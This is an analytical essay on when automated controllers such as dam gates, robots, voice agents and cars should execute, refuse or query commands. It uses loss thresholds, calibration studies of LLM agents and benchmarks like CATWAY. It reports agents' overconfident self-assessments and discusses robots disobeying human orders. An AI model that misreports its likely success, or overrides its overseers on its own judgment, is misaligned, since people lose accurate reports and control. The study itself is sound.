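Across all their methods, the models gave a failed task at least a 70% chance of success in 62% of predictions, and gave a successful task less than a 30% chance in only 11%. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 99% of the time on average, so its predictions could barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

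Errors of this size don't always change the decision. GPT-5.2-Codex's figures amount to an average stated risk of failure of 27%, against an actual risk of 65%. If an agent made the same error about harm on every gate command, the controller would still refuse below the crest, where the threshold t is 0.2, and execute near it, where t is 0.75. With equal costs, t would be 0.5, and the controller would execute commands that were harmful 65% of the time.

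Kaddour and colleagues tried telling the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates reduced ECE much further, to 0.01. But those estimates ranked a successful repair above a failed one only 58% of the time, little better than chance, so after recalibration they gave little information beyond the overall success rate of about a third. For Claude, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 55% to 64% with the bug search, which suggests that the search added some information, although 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

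Models were also overconfident in other tests, to different degrees. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted whether they would complete command-line tasks. Predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their predictions by less than their success fell. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but must be recalibrated before it can be used as a probability.

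Even the ranking of estimates can be unreliable. Lin and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small and older model, on simulated household tasks. A successful run had a higher stated chance of success than a failed one only 29% of the time, so reversing the estimates would have ranked the runs better. Recalibration reduced the calibration error to almost zero, but it did so by making the estimates nearly constant, like those of the controller that reports 0.20 for every command.

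Overconfidence also grew as tasks went on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, answering questions that required several searches, overestimated its chance of success by about 25 points at early steps and 61 at late ones, although only 13 late estimates were available. Lin and colleagues applied a single correction to the estimates of an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, at all steps. ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but overconfidence at late steps hardly changed. An engineer who saw only the overall figure would think the correction had worked. A gate controller could have the same problem if its estimates were good on ordinary days and poor in floods, because few of the cases in the average would be floods.

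Training may make confidence estimates more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The models became better at recognising which tasks they would fail, but not at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used features of an agent's whole run to predict success, and improved on existing methods across eight benchmarks. A controller that must accept or refuse a single command before acting has no such run to examine.

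### Fixed and moving thresholds in a simulation

The robot benchmark *When Robots Say No* compares a fixed refusal threshold with a moving one in a numerical simulation called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym. Commands are represented by risk values with random noise added, and users by equations for trust and mood. The moving threshold changes with the simulated user's trust and mood, and the policy that uses it also chooses between an empathic refusal and one that offers an alternative.

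| Result over 100 simulated episodes | Fixed threshold | Moving threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Risky commands that the robot obeyed and that caused harm | 25.8% | 25.9% |
| Refusals per episode | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| Share of refusals that were justified | 91% | 86% |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Moving the threshold did not make the robot safer, and a slightly larger share of its refusals were wrong. Trust was higher, but the two policies also differed in how they refused, and the simulation's equations produce more trust when refusals are explained. The comparison therefore cannot show that the moving threshold increased trust. It also does not test whether a threshold should move with the quality of the evidence, because this threshold responds only to trust and mood.

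The direction of the adjustment is also unclear. According to the benchmark's description, low trust biases the robot towards refusal. But when trust is low, its formula raises the threshold above which the robot refuses, so the robot refuses less. The formula may be better, because a user who has lost trust is probably closer to switching the robot off, which raises C_R.

In the benchmark, asking the user for clarification halves the noise in a trained robot's next risk estimate. When the researchers removed the options to ask and to propose an alternative, harm from obeyed risky commands rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, while refusals fell only from 14.2 to 13.0 per episode. Because they removed both options together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from asking. In stress tests with unfamiliar users, noisier estimates and other changes, harm rose to 9.9% and refusals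 to 27.9 per episode for the robot with all its options.

The benchmark reports good "calibration" for nearly all these policies, with a score of 0.94 out of 1 for both the fixed and the moving threshold. This score measures whether a robot refuses more often as estimated risk rises. A robot that halved both its risk estimates and its threshold would get the same score, so the score does not show that harm occurs one time in five when the reported risk is 0.2.

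## What the command itself reveals, and claims of emergency

An order to open the spillway is evidence that opening is right, because the person who sent it may know something the gauges do not show. Suppose the controller, going by the gauge alone, puts the probability p that a full opening would do more harm than good at 0.9. The dam's operators order a full opening in 60% of the situations where it is right and in 0.5% of those where it is wrong. The order is then 120 times as probable when opening is right, so the likelihood ratio for harm is 1/120. The odds of harm fall from 9 to 0.075, and p falls to about 0.07. This is below the early-night threshold of 0.2, so the controller should execute the order, although it would have refused on the gauge reading alone.

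The result depends on how careful the operators are. If they order a full opening in 5% of the situations where it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1/12. Then p is about 0.43, and the controller should refuse.

An engineer can easily count this evidence twice. The base rate covers only situations in which someone gave a command, so it already reflects the average sender's judgement. A controller that starts from a base rate of 1% should not lower p again on the grounds that "an operator must have had a reason".

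### When to defer to the sender

The argument for deferring has three premises: the sender is informed, wants the right outcome, and makes fewer mistakes than the controller's model. Any of them can be false, and even when all three are true, they do not always justify obeying.

An operator is informed if they know something the controller does not, for example because they saw the flood from a bridge upstream. An operator looking at the same gauge as the controller may not be informed. If that operator would order a full opening just as often whether or not a flood was coming, the likelihood ratio is 1 and p stays at 0.9. Years of experience change this only if they help the operator read the gauge better than the controller can.

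The sender's good intentions matter because someone could use the same knowledge to do harm. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.07 if an honest operator sent the order and 0.95 if a forger did. If there is a 10% chance that a forger sent it, the overall probability of harm, p, is 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.16, and the controller should still execute the order. It should refuse if the chance of forgery is above about 15%. An honest sender can also want the wrong thing, for example if he cares more about the owner's liability than the valley's losses.

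The risk that an order is a mistake depends on how often the sender is right when the sender and the controller disagree. Suppose opening is right half the time, the operator is correct 95% of the time and the controller's model 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The operator orders a full opening, but the model predicts that opening is wrong. Either the operator is wrong and the model right (0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045), or the operator is right and the model wrong (0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095). The operator is right in 68% of these disagreements, so p is 0.32. The controller should refuse early in the night, when t is 0.2, even though the operator is the better judge. It should obey near the crest, when t is 0.75.

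### Obedience and inferred preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a formal model of deference. A person supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round the robot can take one of several actions, each described by a list of numbers called features. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights, which represent her preferences, but the robot does not. She orders an action, and the robot chooses whether to obey or do something else. Both want the action with the highest value.

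The person is "noisily rational", which means that she usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she orders action a is proportional to

exp(value of a / β)

where β measures how erratic she is. When β is near zero she always orders the best action, and when β is very large she orders at random. If β is 2 and there are two actions whose values differ by 2, she orders the better one about 73% of the time. If their values differ by 10, she does so more than 99% of the time.

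Milli and colleagues compare a blindly obedient robot, which carries out every order, with a robot that estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes whichever action is best on that estimate. They call the average extra value that the second robot obtains the "autonomy advantage". They prove that if the second robot uses the average of the weights it considers possible, each counted by its probability, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot. It behaves exactly like the obedient robot only if the person never makes mistakes, and otherwise it gains by sometimes disobeying.

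A robot can learn more about what a person wants from all her orders than from the latest one alone. Someone who has ordered coffee without sugar 50 times and then orders it with sugar may have pressed the wrong button. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. An erratic person has more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but the robot learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

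**These results assume that the robot has the right model.** If the model lacks a feature that the person cares about, some sensible orders will look like mistakes whatever weights the robot tries. Suppose a gate controller's model includes the reservoir's level but nothing about people on the riverbank. In that model, the best action is either to open the gates fully or to keep them closed, depending on the weight given to lowering the water. Opening them halfway, so that people have time to leave, is never best, so the controller will refuse any order to do it.

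Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could obtain less value than blindly obedient ones. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more often than robots with the correct model, because extra features give a robot more ways to explain an order. They still did better than blindly obedient robots, and with enough orders they learned to ignore the irrelevant features. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

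How the robot estimates the weights also affects how obedient it is. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable, so it follows her first order unless no weights could make that order the best one. Its actions also stay the same if the designer gets β wrong, because a different β only multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number. The theoretically optimal robot lacks this protection, since a wrong β changes how much it relies on her orders relative to its initial beliefs.

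The researchers used the first property to build a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its estimate from that order alone would have led it to obey. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is well below 100%, its model is probably missing a feature, and the robot stays obedient from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when they were not.

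Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err towards obedience in the meantime. Their model supports this advice less strongly for a dam. It assumes that the sender shares the robot's goal, which leaves out forged orders. It also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, but an operator can type the wrong dam's identifier whatever the stakes. Finally, the robot in the model improves because the person's preferences stay the same from round to round. Tonight's flood is new, so the robot can learn little about it from earlier orders, and ten routine orders would not expose a feature missing from the robot's model that matters only in floods.

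### Who spoke, to whom, and what was said

Deferring to an authorised person requires knowing that the command came from one, which can be uncertain with voice-controlled software. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) describes a television advertisement that leads a voice agent to order milk, a guest who tells it to unlock the door, and a parcel that goes to the wrong address because the agent heard "fifteen" as "fifty".

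For the agent to do what an authorised user intended, three conditions must all hold. The speaker was addressing the agent, the speaker was entitled to give the command, and the agent recovered the words correctly. If the agent is 95% confident of each, and the conditions are independent given the audio, the probability that all three hold is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

An agent that checks only its transcript would report 95% confidence, although about one in seven such commands fails at least one condition. To be 99% sure of all three conditions, it would need to be about 99.7% sure of each.

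The conditions may not be independent, since a noisy room makes both the speaker and the words harder to identify. Latif and colleagues point out that the joint probability cannot exceed the smallest of the three probabilities, here 0.95. It also cannot be below 0.85, because the three chances of failure add up to at most 0.15. The chance that at least one condition fails is therefore between 5% and 15%. An engineer who does not know how the errors are related should check whether the decision changes within that range.

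At the dam, the equivalent conditions are that an authorised operator sent the command, meant it for this dam, and had it arrive unaltered. But an authentic command can still be harmful, and a forged or misdirected one can be legitimate. Write a for the probability that all three conditions hold. Then

p = a · (probability of harm if authentic) + (1 − a) · (probability of harm if not)

Suppose 2% of authentic commands and 60% of inauthentic ones are harmful. If a is 0.86, p is about 0.10. Raising each of the three confidences to 0.99 lowers p to about 0.04. Perfect authentication would lower it only to 0.02, which is low enough for a full opening early in the night but too high for an order near the crest to close all the gates, where t is 0.01.

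Latif and colleagues tested the extra checks on recordings from smart glasses, which pick up requests to the device and "side talk", speech meant for someone else. The base agent was Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes sound as input. A separate program, which they call a gate, could hold back actions the model proposed.

| What decides whether to act | Side talk executed | Valid requests served |
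|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 41.2% | 88.4% |
| Confidence in the transcript | 36.5% | 79.0% |
| The model, prompted to reason about who is speaking to whom | 19.4% | 84.7% |
| Gate, judging from the transcript whom the speaker addressed | 21.6% | 83.0% |
| Gate, judging from the audio whom the speaker addressed | 7.9% | 84.6% |

Executing side talk resembles wrongful compliance, and failing to serve a valid request resembles wrongful refusal. Checking the transcript barely reduced the execution of side talk, because side talk often uses the same words as a request. Using the sound to judge whom the speaker was addressing reduced it by four-fifths and lowered the share of valid requests served by about four percentage points. The loss is that small if users successfully answer every question the gate asks. If they successfully answer four in five, the gate serves 79.0% of valid requests.

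These recordings came without voice samples of the authorised user, so they hardly tested the identity check. In another benchmark, a different speaker gives the command, and the agent should stay silent. The model alone stayed silent in 3.1% of cases and the gate in 65.8%. Where voice samples were available, removing the identity check lowered the gate's figure to 52.1%. The benchmark also changes the timing and simulated distance of the speech, so some of that difference may not come from identity.

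### The floored accelerator

Sometimes the uncertainty is about why a command was given. When a driver stopped in front of a wall presses the accelerator to the floor, it is clear who gave the command and what it was. But the driver may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or may be escaping a danger that the car's sensors have not detected.

United Nations Regulation No. 175, on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE), covers this case. According to UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 175*, it came into force on 23 June 2025, with 59 parties. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要*, a summary by Japan's transport ministry, describes the test. The car stands 1.0 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle, and the tester fully presses the accelerator. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% below the speed it would have reached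 with no obstacle there. A car that would otherwise reach 10 km/h may therefore hit the obstacle at up to 7 km/h, and one that would reach 14 km/h at up to 8 km/h.

The regulation originally covered passenger cars without a clutch pedal, and Japan makes it compulsory for new domestic models from September 2028. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* describes an amended version that also covers light goods vehicles and cars already creeping forward. A creeping car must avoid the obstacle or begin suppressing the acceleration by the moment of impact. Both versions require a visual warning to the driver. They also set conditions for deactivating and restoring the system, and the car must show the driver when it is off.

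Deactivation does not help a driver who needs full power unexpectedly. For that driver, the result depends on how well the system tells an error from an escape. Some invented figures show how much the surroundings matter:

| Situation when the driver floors the accelerator | p | C_R | C_E | t | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, facing a shop wall | 0.95 | 100 | 20 | 0.83 | Suppress |
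| Trapped on a railway crossing, barrier ahead | 0.50 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.995 | Accelerate |
| Waiting outside the crossing, barrier ahead | 0.99 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.005 | Suppress |

When a car is on a railway crossing, a wrongful refusal leaves it in front of a train, while a wrongful compliance breaks a barrier. When the car is outside the crossing, the same pedal movement towards a similar barrier would put it on the tracks. A system that measures only the pedal and the distance to the obstacle cannot distinguish these two situations. It would need a map or a camera to determine which side of the barrier the car is on.

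Regulators are aware of the problem. When Japan proposed the rules in 2022, France's expert asked about false positives and Germany's said such systems needed regulation because they could override the driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022) also records that the carmakers' association OICA said regulators had not so far accepted overriding the driver for simpler systems such as automatic emergency braking. In September 2026, a working group on a related global regulation discussed unwarranted activation at intersections and railway crossings, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026).

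Narrow conditions for acting reduce false activation but miss many real errors. Canada presented the working group with 14 real collisions caused by pedal errors. GlobalAutoRegs reports that only a few would have triggered a system built to Regulation No. 175's requirements. The sample is small, and it gives no information about wrongful refusals because every case was a pedal error. But it suggests that a system meeting only the minimum requirements would have a high wrongful-compliance rate. The group planned research in 2026 on whether to broaden the conditions. Broadening them would probably increase false activation too.

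When a driver may have confused the pedals, continued pressure on the accelerator is weak evidence of intent, because a driver who believes it is the brake will probably press harder when the car doesn't stop. Automatic emergency braking systems do treat accelerator pressure as confirmation of intent. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), OICA's representative notes that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking. Pressing it after the car has braked for no reason is good evidence of intent, since an alert driver would do that. But the same rule could let a driver who has confused the pedals cancel braking that was needed.

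The driver's age is evidence too. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as others to press the wrong pedal. If older drivers need to escape danger no more often than anyone else, a full press with a p of 0.60 for a younger driver has a p of about 0.92 for an older one. In front of the shop wall, where t is 0.83, the car would obey the younger driver and overrule the older one. A manufacturer could reasonably decide that treating drivers differently by age is unfair and accept some extra errors to avoid it.

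### Claims of emergency

A sender can also state a reason for the command. Suppose the order to open the spillway comes with a message that a flood will overtop the dam within the hour. If this is true, refusing would cost 480 instead of 40, so t rises from 0.2 to 0.75. A controller that accepts this claim without checking it would execute commands with a p of 0.5, which it would otherwise refuse. This gives a forger a reason to claim an emergency.

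The effect of such claims depends on who makes them. Suppose the dam's owner studies 200 commands to open the spillway fully, all sent by an unusual route. 100 are legitimate, and 100 are forged and harmful. Forty of the legitimate commands come from operators in a real emergency, who all report it. The other 60 come from operators who neither have nor claim one. At first, only four of the forgers claim an emergency, but later all of them do.

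| | Legitimate | Forged | p | t | Better action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before forgers adapt** | | | | | | |
| Emergency claimed | 40 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.75 | Execute | 640 |
| No claim | 60 | 96 | 0.62 | 0.20 | Refuse | 2,400 |
| **After forgers adapt** | | | | | | |
| Emergency claimed | 40 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.75 | Execute | 16,000 |
| No claim | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Execute | 0 |

Before the forgers adapt, a legitimate command is ten times as likely as a forged one to carry the claim. With a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the claim is strong evidence that the command is legitimate, and the total cost is 3,040. After they adapt, the ratio is 2.5, so the claim is weak evidence of harm, and the total cost rises to 16,000.

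The owner would lose the same amount if nobody could claim an emergency. Without claims, every command would have a p of 0.5. The average C_R would be 216, because 40 of the 100 legitimate commands would cost 480 to refuse and 60 would cost 40. The threshold would be about 0.57, so the controller would execute all 200 commands, at a cost of 16,000. Allowing emergency claims therefore saved the owner 12,960 when forgers seldom made them, but saves nothing once every forger does.

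The controller still has to execute the claimed commands, because refusing them would leave 40 real emergencies unaddressed, at a cost of 19,200. At a threshold of 0.75, it should tolerate up to three forged commands for every real emergency. The forgers therefore succeed even if the controller no longer treats claims of emergency as reliable, because refusing a real one costs so much. With more than 120 forgers, refusing would have the lower total cost, and the controller would then refuse operators in real emergencies too.

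Forged claims raise p but don't change C_R, which is an average over legitimate commands only. Exaggeration by legitimate operators lowers C_R. If the 60 operators without an emergency also start claiming one, perhaps because it gets faster results, the average C_R for claimed commands falls from 480 to 216. Every sender now makes the claim, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the controller is in the same position as if no one made claims.

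### Evidence that a forger cannot supply for free

A claim keeps its value if it is harder to make falsely than truthfully. An upstream gauge can provide this kind of evidence, because a forger's message does not change the river. Suppose the gauge registers a flood in 95% of real emergencies and gives a false flood reading 5% of the time otherwise. The controller now ignores what senders claim and looks only at the gauge:

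| Upstream gauge | Real emergencies | Other legitimate commands | Forged | Better action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 38 | 3 | 5 | Execute | 800 |
| No flood | 2 | 57 | 95 | Refuse | 3,240 |

The total cost is 4,040, almost as low as before the forgers adapted, and the forgers can no longer raise it by changing what they claim. The controller still refuses commands in two real emergencies, at a cost of 960. It should accept that, because executing all the commands in the second row would cost 15,200.

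The gauge must be independent of the command. If whoever forges the command can also make the gauge show a flood in half the cases, the first row contains about 52 or 53 forged commands instead of five. The total cost rises to 11,640, and the gauge reduces it by only about a third as much as before. A second gauge on the same network might fail in the same way, so adding instruments helps only if one intrusion cannot alter them all.

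A separate emergency credential, held by a second person, works on the same principle. Suppose operators obtain it in 36 of the 40 real emergencies, while forgers obtain it for ten of their 100 commands. The controller executes the 46 commands that carry the credential, at a cost of 1,600, and refuses the rest, at a cost of 4,320. The total of 5,920 is higher than with the gauge, mostly because four real emergencies now go unanswered. Operators would probably fail to obtain the credential more often in a severe flood, when the second person may be out of reach.

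The owner could also review each claimed emergency afterwards and penalise false claims. This should deter operators who expect to be identified, including the 60 who might otherwise exaggerate. It does little against a forger using stolen credentials, since the review would lead first to the person they were stolen from. A severe penalty may also deter an operator who is only 60% sure that a flood is coming, even though near the crest the controller should receive and execute that operator's command.

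## Asking, delaying or acting in part

Besides obeying or refusing outright, a gate controller that is uncertain about an order to open the spillway can phone the duty engineer, open the gates partway, or refuse but let the operator overrule it. Each of these is a third action with its own losses, and adding one to the loss table replaces the single refusal threshold with two.

### Two thresholds from one loss table

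CATWAY, the robot controller that Derner described in November 2026, checks each instruction and then executes it, asks about it or refuses it. For two of the kinds of instruction it distinguishes, the losses are:

| | Execute | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Unsafe** | 20 | 2 | 0 |

"Clear" and "unsafe" correspond roughly to legitimate and harmful, although Derner also counts an instruction as unsafe if it comes from an unauthorised person, even when obeying would do good. Asking about an unsafe instruction is worse than asking about a clear one, because a person who insists may get the robot to carry out the unsafe one.

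Write A_L for the cost of asking about a legitimate command and A_H for the cost of asking about a harmful one. The three average costs are:

execute: p · C_E

ask: (1 − p) · A_L + p · A_H

refuse: (1 − p) · C_R

Comparing asking with each of the other two actions gives the two thresholds:

**execute if p < A_L / (A_L + C_E − A_H)**

**refuse if p > (C_R − A_L) / (C_R − A_L + A_H)**

With the robot's losses, the lower threshold is 1/(1 + 18) = 1/19, or about 0.05, and the upper one is 3/(3 + 2) = 3/5. The robot asks when p is between them. If it could not ask, its only threshold would be 4/(4 + 20) = 1/6. It would then execute an instruction with p = 0.1, at an average loss of 2, compared with 1.1 for asking. It would refuse one with p = 0.3, at an average loss of 2.8, compared with 1.3 for asking.

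Raising the cost of executing an unsafe instruction now leads to more questions instead of more refusals. If that cost, C_E, rises from 20 to 100, the lower threshold falls to 1/99, but the upper one stays at 3/5 because it does not depend on C_E. With only two actions, the same change would lower the refusal threshold from 1/6 to 1/26.

Asking has the most to offer at p = t, where executing and refusing cost the same. If it is not cheaper there, it is not cheaper anywhere. Setting p = t in the three average costs gives a quick test of whether a middle region exists:

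**A_L / C_R + A_H / C_E < 1**

For the robot this is 1/4 + 2/20 = 0.35, so asking is the best choice in a wide range of cases. The same test applies to any intermediate action.

### What a question is worth

Checking the camera on the relay cabinet had no cost, but asking most questions does. Suppose that early in the night, when C_R is 40 and C_E is 160, the controller can phone the dam's duty engineer at a cost of 2. The engineer confirms 95% of legitimate commands and mistakenly confirms 10% of harmful ones. The controller executes the command if the engineer confirms it and otherwise refuses.

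| p | Best action without asking | Average cost after a free answer | Saving | Worth a price of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Execute, 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 | No |
| 0.20 | Either, 32 | 4.8 | 27.2 | Yes |
| 0.80 | Refuse, 8 | 13.2 | None | No |

Asking is worthwhile only if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the burden of asking. At p = 0.80, asking cannot reduce the expected loss, because even a confirmation from the engineer would leave p at about 0.30, above the refusal threshold of 0.2. The controller would have to refuse whatever the engineer said, and obeying the answer would be worse than refusing without asking.

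Asking about a legitimate command costs 2 for the call plus 5% of 40, so A_L is 4. Asking about a harmful one costs 2 plus 10% of 160, so A_H is 18. The controller should therefore ask when p is between about 0.03 and 0.67. If the call were free, the engineer's mistakes would still limit the range to about 0.01 to 0.70.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to order a test. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Pauker and Kassirer showed that an imperfect final test splits the threshold for treating a disease into two. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, and treats without testing above the upper one. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that before such a test exists, a fever alone justifies treatment in countries where malaria is endemic, because the disease can kill a young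 child and treatment is fairly cheap. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives an example where testing would be a waste, because the patient is so likely to have tuberculosis that even a negative result would leave the probability above the treatment threshold.

Some software agents apply the rule directly. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes an agent that estimates the expected gain from each question it might ask and acts when none exceeds a fixed penalty per question. An agent that instead asks until its uncertainty falls below some level may ask questions whose answers could not change its decision.

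In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that simulates the user's possible answers before deciding whether to ask a question. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% while asking roughly five times as many questions. When the user could easily correct a mistake, the assistant often calculated that asking had no advantage over acting.

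Easy correction has the same effect at the dam. When staff watch the downstream gauge, C_E is 40 instead of 160, so A_H falls to 6 and the lower threshold rises from about 0.03 to 0.11. The controller can then execute commands with a p of 0.05 without phoning anyone.

### Why emergencies leave less room for questions

A question takes time. Suppose that waiting for a reply adds the same amount to both of the robot's asking costs:

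| Added cost of delay | Ask if clear | Ask if unsafe | Execute below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2.17 | 3.17 | 4.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

As the loss from asking about a clear instruction rises, the two thresholds move towards each other. They meet at 1/6, the threshold for a robot that cannot ask, when that loss reaches about 3.2. From then on, asking no longer reduces the expected loss. A loss of 3.2 is still less than the loss of 4 from refusing a clear instruction, but the robot doesn't know that the instruction is clear.

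At a dam, delay does harm mostly when the command is legitimate, because waiting before rejecting a forged one loses nothing. Near the crest, C_R is 480. Suppose that opening the spillway after waiting for the engineer costs 240 in a real emergency. A_L is then 2 + 0.95 × 240 + 0.05 × 480 = 254, while A_H is still 18. The controller should ask only when p is between about 0.64 and 0.93.

The region is now less than half its former size and has shifted to higher values of p. At p = 0.5 the controller should now open the gates without phoning, because phoning would cost 136 on average and executing costs 80. At p = 0.8 it should still phone, because it would otherwise refuse, and if the command is legitimate, opening the gates late is better than not opening them. In an emergency, therefore, the first questions the controller should drop are those about commands that are probably legitimate.

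The controller also needs a rule for when nobody answers. Early in the night, silence is good evidence of harm, because the engineer nearly always confirms a legitimate command. But the telephone lines may fail in a severe flood. If half of legitimate commands and 90% of harmful ones then go unconfirmed, silence is only 1.8 times as probable under a harmful command, and raises p from 0.5 to 0.64. That is below the refusal threshold of 0.75 near the crest, so the controller should open the gates if no reply comes in time, whereas a rule that treated silence as "no" would make it refuse.

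### CATWAY on three sets of instructions

Derner's full loss table has two more kinds of instruction. An ambiguous instruction has several reasonable readings, such as an order for "a bolt" where there are three types. The loss is 5 for executing it, 0 for asking and 3 for refusing. An infeasible instruction needs an object or ability that the robot lacks. The loss is 3 for executing it, 1 for asking and 0 for refusing. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous, the robot never refuses, and it executes when it is more than 5/6 sure that the instruction is clear.

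To estimate the probabilities, a language model labels the instruction ten times, each time as one of the four kinds. It then rates the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1 in an eleventh answer. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, combines the labels and ratings into four probabilities, and the robot takes the action with the lowest average loss. Another version, CATWAY-Lite, needs fewer answers because it replaces the ten labels with one answer in which the model gives the four probabilities.

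Derner used three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step, which makes six configurations. He fitted the formula on 432 household instructions and then left it unchanged for three test sets:

- 441 other household instructions
- 181 instructions for two new robots, an arm in an assembly cell and a delivery robot in a research building
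- 198 instructions from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation benchmark by other researchers that contains no unsafe instructions

The household and new-robot sets contain 142 unsafe instructions, so the six configurations made 852 decisions about them. The losses in this table are averages per instruction:

| Method | Model answers per decision | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV | Unsafe instructions executed, of 852 |
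|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 | 0 |
| CATWAY-Lite | 2 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 | 2 |
| Ten labels only | 10 | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 | 0 |
| Conformal set rule | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Top-probability threshold | 10 | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 | 1 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 | 5 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 | 1 |
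| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 | 3 |

The direct prompt asks the model whether to execute, ask or refuse, while the unguarded agent starts writing the robot's plan. In all 18 household comparisons (three alternatives in six configurations), CATWAY had a significantly lower loss than these two and the prompt that states the losses. Its loss was also significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons with the new robots and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV, and it was never significantly higher.

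CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration, though its true rate of executing such instructions may be above zero. Out of 852 responses across the configurations, it refused 849 times and asked the user a question three times. It refused in those three cases too, after a scripted user replied "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead".

The low losses came with more questions and fewer prompt executions of clear instructions on household tasks:

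| Method | Household: asked / clear executed | New robots: asked / clear executed | TRUST-NAV: asked / clear executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 29% / 72% | 27% / 93% | 31% / 77% |
| Conformal set rule | 19% / 86% | 25% / 97% | 29% / 81% |
| Prompt that states the losses | 18% / 91% | 28% / 97% | 34% / 86% |
| Direct prompt | 23% / 92% | 26% / 98% | 56% / 88% |

About 20% of the household instructions were ambiguous, so a perfect controller would have asked about 20% of them.

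The losses in the first table cover only the robot's first response and assign no loss to a question about an ambiguous instruction. When Derner assigned a loss of 1 to every question and added the errors made after the reply, CATWAY's average rose to 0.615 on the household set and 0.352 for the new robots. He also recalculated the original losses with the loss for asking tripled, which raised CATWAY's household loss from 0.277 to 0.488. At that level, there is no middle region between clear and unsafe in which the robot should ask, because 3/4 + 6/20 is more than 1, but it should still ask about ambiguous instructions.

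**Most of the difference in loss comes from commands that are not harmful.** The direct prompt executed no unsafe household instruction, yet its household loss was three times CATWAY's, so almost all of that loss must come from mistakes with the other three kinds of instruction. The study is good evidence that assigning a penalty to questions helps a robot handle ambiguous and impossible requests. It provides much less evidence on whether asking reduces harm, because the models recognised nearly all the unsafe instructions without asking.

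### Where simpler methods did as well

Two simpler methods used the same ten labels and were fitted on the same 432 instructions. The conformal set rule keeps every label that is plausible given the ten answers, and usually asks if more than one remains. The top-probability threshold acts on the most likely label if its probability is high enough and otherwise asks. CATWAY was significantly better than either method on household instructions only with Claude Haiku and Gemma without reasoning. Derner found no significant difference on the other two sets of instructions, and the conformal set rule had the lowest average loss on TRUST-NAV.

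The prompt that states the losses needs one model answer instead of eleven. Outside the household set, this prompt was significantly worse than CATWAY in only two of the six configurations, Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna without reasoning. If a model reliably follows stated losses, its owner may not need a more elaborate method, but the owner has to test whether it does.

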